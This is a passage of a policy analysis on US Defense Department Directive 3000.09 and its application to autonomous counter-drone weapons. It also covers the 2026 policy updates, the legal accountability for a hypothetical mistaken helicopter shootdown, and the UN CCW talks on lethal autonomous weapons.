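The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is designed to let a person stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and supervised ones with a human on the loop.

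The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The SMASH rifle sight would qualify as semi-autonomous, and so would an interceptor that homes in on a drone its pilot has chosen.

The categories depend on what a weapon does, whether or not it uses machine learning. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that circles for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library and attacks the source of a match. Patriot followed fixed rules in 2003, but its automatic mode would still count as operator-supervised autonomy.

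An operator can approve a specific group of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but the directive expressly excludes a general class or type of target. A turret therefore remains semi-autonomous if its operator approves the eight drones now approaching from the north, but becomes autonomous if its commander lets it shoot, between 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., at anything its software labels a Shahed.

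Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. Defenders would face the same problem if eight attacking drones split up and a friendly drone crossed their path.

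### What "human judgment" requires

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which need not include control of each shot. It also quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander who chose the hours, the sector and the permitted targets the evening before might therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the drones.

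The flexibility is reasonable because a crew facing a missile can't deliberate for as long as an analyst studying flight records. But the standard gives an inquiry little to measure a decision against. For example, the directive doesn't establish whether four seconds is enough time to approve an engagement.

Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, an officer ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that they would fire at once. A display that met this requirement would have warned the officer.

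The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators have the necessary training. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations around the world, must use each weapon in keeping with its testing and approval. The directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.

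These duties would help an inquiry identify who had failed to do what, but they don't establish how to divide the blame if the commander, operator and developer each contributed to a mistake. The directive also accepts some risk of error. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not holding fire altogether.

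Practice may fall short of the written policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the directive also requires monitoring of weapons in case changes in the software or surroundings call for new tests, and the answers raise doubts about whether this will happen.

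### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results, the operators' training and the legal review. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the review, but must now notify Congress.

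Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had yet tried to get a weapon through this process. The exemptions therefore matter a great deal to developers. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks"
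- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force

All but the semi-autonomous exemption apply only to weapons aimed at materiel, meaning equipment and not people.

The exemption for defending installations and crewed vehicles covers much of what counter-drone units do, but each of its conditions narrows it. The defence must be local, so a network of guns defending a border region against drones would probably not qualify, though the weapon may stand some distance from the base. The installation must have personnel, which seems to exclude an unstaffed radar site. The weapon must intercept an attempted attack that is either "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, meaning one large enough to overwhelm the defenders, but the directive defines neither term. A quadcopter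 diving at a barracks is surely a time-critical attack, but one that hovers for ten minutes to film the fence may not be attacking at all.

The exemptions remove only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment. The Pentagon's acquisition rules should also require each programme to record why its weapon qualifies for an exemption, both before formal development and before fielding. An inquiry could use that record to find out who decided that a gun was exempt.

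Allen had also asked whether developers would need a new senior review each time they retrained a machine-learning model. Under the 2023 text, they need one only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the weapon falls outside its original approval. Teaching an anti-drone turret to recognise trucks would require a new review, but adding recordings of one new quadcopter to a classifier's training data probably would not.

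### Four counter-drone systems under the rules

The following four systems are invented, and all of them defend a staffed base.

| System | What it does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation tool | Ranks drones and proposes a weapon; an operator approves each engagement | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun | Picks drones and fires; an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if used against time-critical or saturation attacks |
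| Automatic jammer | Jams anything its classifier labels a drone; nobody watches | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| Unsupervised interceptor | Launches on a radar alarm, picks a drone and hits it; nobody can call it off | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The recommendation tool counts as semi-autonomous no matter how quickly the operator approves its advice, because the definition doesn't depend on how much the operator can check. If the tool only displays advice and isn't part of a weapon, the directive may not apply to it. If an update added a setting that let the tool fire the gun by itself, the combined system would have an autonomous mode and would need either the exemption for supervised defence or the senior review.

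The gun is supervised only if the operator can stop it in time. If it fires 14 rounds a second and the operator needs three seconds to recognise a helicopter and press the stop button, it will fire 42 rounds before it stops. A five-second warning before the first burst would give the operator a real chance to intervene, but a Shahed flying at 200 kilometres an hour would get almost 280 metres closer in that time, more than a quarter of a one-kilometre range. An engineer who shortened the warning to two seconds could leave the operator too little time to prevent the first burst, even if the paperwork still described the gun as operator-supervised.

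The jammer is exempt from the senior review even though it has the least human involvement during an engagement. This is probably because jamming usually does less harm than shooting, and the harm is often reversible. But the brigade in Iraq and Syria found that a powerful burst could block a base's wireless alarms, and a jammed drone can fall on someone. An automatic laser like the one in Texas would be harder to classify, because the directive doesn't define "kinetic" and a laser can destroy its target by burning it.

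The interceptor needs the senior review because nobody chooses its target and nobody can stop it. If an operator could abort the interception, the exemption for supervised defence might apply. If an operator instead chose the target before launch, the interceptor would be semi-autonomous and could be exempt, even though nobody could recall it. The directive accepts such "fire and forget" weapons provided crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target.

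A single click on a radar track can therefore exempt an interceptor, although the operator may know very little about the target. The condition is also harder to meet when many friendly drones are in the air. If an interceptor loses its target and locks on to another without the operator's approval, it has in effect selected a target itself.

### The human-in-the-loop rule that isn't there

Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office said in 2021 that policy required a person in the decision. ASDNews quotes him as saying, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop".

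Allen wrote, "He is simply wrong." According to Allen, neither the 2012 directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement, and the directive expressly exempted from senior review the kind of defence that Pelini's office was developing. The 2023 text has no such requirement either. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flow chart, ethical principles and a working group but imposed no major new limits.

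Pelini may have been right about what crews could do at the time. The article also attributes the requirement for a human in the loop to rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the directive and can be changed by commanders without rewriting it. But Pelini cited policy, and Allen's reading fits the directive's text much better.

Pelini's team wrote the operational requirements for defences against small drones, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Plan to Counter Small Drones Hinges on Interoperability* (2021), so this misunderstanding could have led them to rule out designs that the Pentagon allowed. The misunderstanding can also reassure the public about a safeguard that doesn't exist. In June 2026 an unnamed defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI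 Policy Is Up For Debate*. If a supervised gun shot down a friendly helicopter, investigators might find that nobody had approved the shot and that the directive had not required anyone to.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that.

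The memorandum also states that commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable", but the sentence refers to "these obligations", and those listed just before it concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't expressly cover a mistaken engagement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers more broadly to preserving clear lines of accountability in fielded systems. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct what they do. A fire-and-forget interceptor might not meet that requirement after launch.

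A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict US access to bases and airspace, he added, which gave adversaries a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including mistakes caused by software that only recommends targets, and whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk of manipulation.

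The Patriot shootdowns support the concern about friendly fire, since air defences share the sky with friendly aircraft. But supervised base defences are already exempt from the senior review, so weakening it would have little effect on how the military fields them. Cutting testing or training would affect them much more, and Gallego also warns against shorter testing in his letter.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-identification research described earlier, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could also pass a law to keep people central to decisions about force. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

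Some supporters of an update want clearer definitions. Just Security wants the Pentagon to explain how much a specific target group may change before an operator must approve it again. It also notes that some weapons can act autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because their users have chosen to run them that way. A change of orders could therefore change a turret's category without any change to the machine.

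CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a larger change: extending the directive's definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bondar and Mande argue that software directing many weapons may make the decision to strike, while the directive's readers still think mainly of the drone or missile that carries it out. If a program like Lattice assigned and launched interceptors by itself, reviewers would then have to examine the program as well as the interceptors.

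This makes sense for a base where one program controls a jammer, a gun and a dozen interceptors, because an inquiry into a wrong launch would need to start with that program. But Bondar and Mande also suggest covering any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include mapping and planning tools that never select a target. The existing definition may already cover software that fires a gun, since that software is arguably part of the weapon system. Clear guidance on this point could achieve most of what they want.

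As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new headquarters for drone warfare but mentions no new directive. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the notification need not be public, so the Pentagon could have updated the directive without announcing it. The 2023 version is the latest known.

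### More discretion for base commanders

Directive 3000.09 covers how weapons may work, and separate guidance covers when commanders at bases in the United States may stop a drone. In January 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) called for immediate action to protect bases. Inspectors had visited ten installations where drones had intruded and found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed. The Department of War (the secondary name for the Department of Defense since 2025) later acknowledged this.

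Hegseth had already signed new guidance on 8 December 2025, which the task force announced in January in the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. According to the department's *Fact Sheet*, the guidance replaced about ten older memoranda. Commanders may now act against drones beyond the base fence, and unauthorised surveillance can count as a threat. They are to judge the "totality of circumstances". The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give commanders as much flexibility as possible.

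This leaves the decision to an identifiable person, which should help accountability. A commander who no longer has to reconcile ten memoranda can also act sooner. But broad criteria make it harder to show afterwards that a commander decided wrongly, because almost any drone near a base could look threatening in some circumstances. The guidance gave commanders 60 days to write procedures for their own installations. Investigators of a mistaken engagement may find those local procedures more useful than the national policy.

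The wider definition of a threat doesn't necessarily widen the exemption for automatic weapons. A commander might have authority to stop a quadcopter that is filming a hangar, but filming is not obviously a time-critical attack. Using a supervised gun in automatic mode against such drones could therefore fall outside the gun's exemption, and combatant commanders must prevent that use unless the weapon has specific approval. An automatic jammer would still be exempt under the directive, because its exemption doesn't depend on an attack.

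### Recording delay as a "risk of inaction"

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on the approvals commanders need before using counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now treat delays in handling requests for approval as operational risks. The memorandum ordered a review of how units get permission to use radio frequencies, and directed the task force to keep a central store of safety assessments that units can share. It also called for a single software approval process, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests.

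A corrected version followed on 5 November, four days before the departments' interagency agreement. Under the corrected version, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The corrections mainly changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

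Hegseth's reason was that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, the task force's spokesman, said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Hegseth had reasoned similarly in a July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, writing that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

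The case for keeping such records is strong. An official may have to explain approving a faulty jammer after an accident, but may never have to explain leaving a request unanswered for six months. The public still doesn't know who refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones, or why. A register of denials that included names and reasons would at least have given investigators that information.

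The rule applies to officials who handle requests, so it affects engagements indirectly, through the equipment and permissions that crews receive. It doesn't require operators to record each drone they decide not to shoot.

That effect could still be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that officials receive 100 requests for jammers, and 10 of the jammers have a hidden fault that could disrupt aircraft navigation. A careful reviewer spends two weeks on each request and finds eight of the faults. A quick reviewer approves all 100 on the first day. If each fault has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an accident within a year, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the quick reviewer's approvals cause none. After a year, the quick reviewer would probably have no accidents on record, while the careful reviewer would have 100 delays.

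The careful reviewer may be wrong, however. Finding eight faults prevents an average of 0.4 accidents a year, but the delays leave bases without jammers for a total of 200 weeks, or nearly four years. If an accident and a successful drone attack did equal harm, the delay would do more harm than it prevented wherever a jammer would stop more than about one successful attack per base every ten years. Bases in Iraq and Syria faced drones so often in late 2023 that waiting would have been hard to justify. Most published accounts of drones over bases in the United States describe intrusions and suspected surveillance, and the September memorandum deals mainly with sites there. More time for safety checks is easier to justify at those sites, unless officials expect a rare attack to be much worse than an accident.

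Vincent's accounts of the memoranda mention no matching requirement to record approvals that later proved wrong. Serious mistakes leave records anyway, since a downed aircraft leads to an investigation. Smaller ones, such as jamming a surveyor's drone or briefly disrupting a hospital's radios, may never be reported to the task force. If the task force counts every delay but only the worst wrong engagements, officials have a reason to approve requests they would otherwise question. This pressure would be strongest for requests to use jammers, because mistaken jamming is the easiest to overlook.

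The task force could correct much of this by recording both kinds of error in one register, along with the reason for each denial and what happened afterwards. A denial that uncovered a dangerous fault would then count in the reviewer's favour. The inspector general could also check for a bias towards approval. In April 2026, before Hegseth signed either memorandum, that office began evaluating how the armed services carry out the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026).

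## Who answers for a wrong engagement: the legal debate and the UN talks

Courts, military investigators and foreign governments may all look for someone to hold responsible when a counter-drone system kills the wrong people, but they apply different tests.

During an armed conflict, drones regularly attack an American base abroad. At dusk, a local hospital's helicopter comes over a ridge, outside its usual route. The classifier labels it a hostile drone with 93% confidence. The operator has about ten seconds before the target is too close for a missile, and pointing a camera at it would take five seconds. The operator approves the engagement after six seconds without using the camera, and the missile kills the crew of three.

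The commander had ordered operators to engage any track that scored above 90% and sent no encrypted friend-or-foe reply. Civilian helicopters cannot send that reply. Officials had approved the system after testing it on drones and birds, but not helicopters.

### The operator

The most serious charge against the operator would be a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack medical transport that displays a protective emblem such as the red cross. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator meant to attack such transport. The operator believed the target was a drone, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the required intent.

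Some courts have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003 when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. But the 93% score would be weak evidence of recklessness. If the score is accurate, 7% of tracks like this one are something other than a hostile drone. If one in 50 of those is a crewed aircraft, the chance of killing a crew is 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.0014, or about 1 in 700. Many people would accept that risk to stop a drone that might hit a barracks. The charge would be much stronger if the operator had just heard over the radio that a medical helicopter was due.

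American military prosecutors could also bring lesser charges. Involuntary manslaughter can rest on culpable negligence, which is gross carelessness that disregards the danger to others. Negligent homicide and dereliction of duty can rest on ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable operator with the same training would have used the camera, which would have left five seconds to recognise the helicopter. That would be harder if everyone on the crew usually approved within six seconds and their leaders had praised them for it.

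Courts generally judge such decisions on what the person could know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of needlessly destroying property in northern Norway, because he had wrongly but honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. Most of what the helicopter's operator knew came from the screen, so the operator's guilt would depend partly on how someone else had designed that screen.

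### The commander

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates. Prosecutors must prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. But a classifier cannot commit a crime, and if the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no underlying crime for which the commander could be liable.

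The commander's own decisions offer a better basis for legal responsibility. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who orders fire without a camera check near a route that medical helicopters use could breach that duty.

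Such a breach is not automatically a crime, though a military court might treat it as dereliction. Prosecutors would need to prove that the commander knew or should have known about the medical flights, and that a safer order was practical. The commander could reply that taking five seconds to check the camera would have let drones through. Records of earlier attacks would help test that claim.

### The officials and the supplier

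For the officials who approved the system, the 1-in-700 risk adds up over many engagements. A base that fires on 35 such tracks a year would kill a crew about once every 20 years on average, and 20 such bases would together kill about one crew a year. The officials were therefore in the best position to foresee the deaths, but they face little legal risk.

If the crew's families sued the officials over their work, the US government would normally replace the officials as defendant under the Westfall Act of 1988. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the government but excludes those arising abroad or from wartime combat. A criminal charge would need much stronger evidence, such as proof that an official had hidden a failed test. A reprimand or hostile questions in Congress would be more likely, provided someone had recorded who accepted the lack of helicopter tests.

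The families could sue the supplier instead. In an ordinary product liability case, they would have to prove that a defect in the product caused the deaths, but often not that the supplier was careless. The defect could be in the design, if the classifier labels helicopters as drones, or in the warnings, if the manual omits this weakness.

Military suppliers have extra protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch, the family argued, had a faulty design. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if three conditions are met:

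- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met those specifications
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not

Machine learning complicates the first condition. Officials may have approved a performance target, such as catching 95% of drones, without examining how the model tells a drone from a helicopter. A court might find that target too vague to count as a precise specification. The third condition would depend on the supplier's documents. A supplier that had warned about the lack of helicopters in the training data would be much less exposed to liability than one that had seen the error in its own tests and not disclosed it.

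Courts can dismiss a claim that arises from combat even if the supplier fails these conditions. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner shot down by USS Vincennes sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to contractors.

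### The state

A state is responsible in international law for what its armed forces do, even if soldiers exceed their orders. No one has to identify a guilty individual. To claim reparation, the helicopter's home country would have to prove that the United States had breached an obligation, such as the duty to verify targets.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches that duty, so the United States could defend the shot on much the same grounds as the operator could. The home country would also need a court with jurisdiction over the dispute, and there may be none.

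Governments sometimes pay without admitting a breach. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of Iranians killed in the Vincennes shootdown, without accepting legal liability. Such payments help families, but a government can make them without explaining its decision, which is also part of accountability.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap. He assumes that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths, then asks who that could be when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the risk of error, or if the machine learned to act in ways they could not predict. The commander did not control the machine's choice, and the more autonomous the machine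 is, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

In the helicopter case a person approved the shot. Sparrow's argument would apply more directly if the system had fired by itself, but even then, Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than a classifier that sorts objects into categories chosen by engineers. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but testers could have measured how often the classifier mislabelled helicopters. The people who decided whether to run that test had some control over the outcome.

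Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armed forces already share responsibility along a chain of command, and that commanders answer for how they use and constrain a weapon. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputed the premise that commanders lack control over the harm an autonomous weapon does. He argued that being in command can itself give a person enough control to be responsible.

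Both replies apply well to the commander who set the 90% rule, since a required camera check would probably have saved the crew. They are weaker if nobody told the commander that testers had left out helicopters. The brigade in Iraq and Syria had a similar problem when its commanders didn't know about a missile safety feature that engineers had programmed. In such cases, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who had the information and did not pass it on.

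Another reply is that states can be held responsible when no individual can. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual committed a crime. This would compensate the families and give governments a financial reason to test how their systems respond to helicopters. It would not fully answer Sparrow, who is concerned with deserved blame, because the taxpayers who fund the compensation did nothing wrong.

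Several people could have prevented the deaths in the helicopter case, so there does not seem to be a true gap. But each person's share of the fault may be too small for a criminal conviction.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest an accident may get most of the blame even when many people share the fault. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, people had to take over from complex automation as it failed.

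The operator in the helicopter case would be easy to blame. The system's log would show that one named person approved the engagement in six seconds without using the camera. The 90% rule would be in an order issued weeks earlier, and the lack of a helicopter test might not be recorded anywhere. A finding of "operator error" would be accurate but would leave out most of what went wrong.

Even if Elish's argument is right, the operator is partly to blame, because the camera was available and there was just enough time to use it. A fair inquiry would compare the blame each person receives with what that person could have changed. The operator could have used the camera, the commander could have required it, and the officials could have ordered a test on helicopters. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown examined causes well beyond the crew's actions, but the Tower 22 investigators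 put much of the blame on the people in the operations centre.

### What meaningful human control would require

Many campaigners and governments want rules that secure human control before a weapon is used. Article 36, a British weapons-policy organisation, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments have not agreed on a definition, but the phrase generally means that people must understand a weapon, limit what it can do and be able to intervene. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it, which includes understanding how it functions.

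Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) offers one way to make the idea more concrete. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. In the helicopter case, the commander's written profile was a hostile drone, but the profile the system applied was anything that the classifier scored above 90% and that gave no encrypted reply, which could include a hospital's helicopter. A commander with meaningful control would know about that difference.

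That commander would also need the medical flight plans, and would have to give operators enough time and evidence to reject a wrong label. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists further elements from a draft then under discussion at the UN, including limits on target types, time, area and the number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon, and assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission settings.

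Speed makes this harder. In *On Hyperwar* (2017), the retired Marine general John Allen and the technologist Amir Husain predicted fighting so fast that humans would take almost no part in individual decisions. Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* describes how commanders can also fall behind because a command network gives them more information than they can absorb.

A commander who cannot keep up with individual shots can still control them by setting limits in advance. But a software update can change what the 90% rule covers even if nobody changes the order, so commanders may need more time to review new software than to approve any single engagement.

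### Proposals to preserve control

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called on states to provide training and understandable interfaces, and to reduce automation bias. In the helicopter case, the screen could have shown "not tested on helicopters" beside the score and opened the camera view automatically. This would probably have helped more than a general warning to be careful. However, the draft set no minimum time for a decision and no test of whether operators catch errors, so a state might still comply if its display is clear but operators approve the recommendations without checking them.

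Tamper-resistant records would help investigators after a wrong engagement. One method gives each log entry a short code computed from the entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match, and anyone who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This method cannot recover information that nobody recorded, so a log that covers only the console could strengthen the case against the operator while leaving out everyone else. To avoid that, the log would also have to cover the commander's settings and the officials' tests.

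A third proposal is to automate the search and tracking but require a human to approve the engagement. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) quotes Adam Robertson of Fortem, an American company whose drones catch other drones in nets, as saying that the company's customers want a human in the loop "without exception". But human approval did not save the helicopter's crew, because the operator approved the shot without using the camera.

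Limits on area and duration can reduce wrong engagements even when nobody has time to check each target. Suppose a system fires automatically and mislabels 2% of medical helicopters as targets. If it runs all day over an area that six medical flights cross daily, it will fire on one about every eight days. If the commander allows automatic fire only from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. and close to the base, where a medical flight passes once in ten days, the same classifier will cause such an error about once every 500 days, or 60 times less often. Operators then have to approve shots at drones outside those hours or that area, and may miss some of them.

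Older autonomous weapons operated under similar limits on target types, duration and area, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). This proposal relies less on a tired operator than the other three do, and it leaves a clear record of what the commander decided.

### The UN talks and the decision of 21 November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, their expert group adopted a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a later preparatory meeting that these elements include human control and judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript (United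 Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

The report left out several provisions that would have helped to investigate the helicopter's loss. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute. Without a traceability provision, a state could meet the remaining terms and still be unable to work out why its classifier gave a helicopter a score of 93%.

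By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

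The decision came early on 21 November, after a five-day conference in Geneva had run overtime. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Drafts late in the week proposed a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and nonbinding elements. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 a.m. the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

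Løvold supports a treaty and calls the result a setback. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, was more positive, telling reporters that the parties had agreed to develop an international instrument over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The two accounts are compatible because states have agreed to write an instrument but have not agreed on whether it will bind them, and any one of them can block the result. In the meantime, a counter-drone commander has no new international obligations.

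### How the text treats defence against drones

In Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the chair of the talks listed whether to include existing defensive systems as one of the controversial points.

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explained on the day of adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose.

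On that reading, the UN definition probably covers a gun built to shoot drones if it can also kill people without an operator's intervention, but probably doesn't cover a jammer. The American directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, exempts many supervised defences from its senior review. The UN definition is only a working one, and states could still agree to exclude some defensive systems.

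The helicopter case shows a possible loophole. If the missile system had an automatic mode, the definition would seem to cover it, even though an operator approved this shot. If it had no such mode, the operator's six-second approval would put it outside the definition, and the rules on human control would not apply, although the crew would have died in the same way.

Sari also raises a problem for networked defences. An earlier draft covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, and the phrase "operating together" is looser. In a network, one radar may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third site may fire, and these roles can change between engagements. A shared radar or a program such as Lattice might therefore count as part of a weapon and need a legal review. This could help investigators trace an error beyond the base that fired, but it could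 also require reviews of equipment that contributes very little to an engagement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would treat uncrewed targets differently from people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC reasons that such objects are much less likely to be civilian than objects that armed forces use only temporarily, such as a bus that carries soldiers one day and civilians the next.

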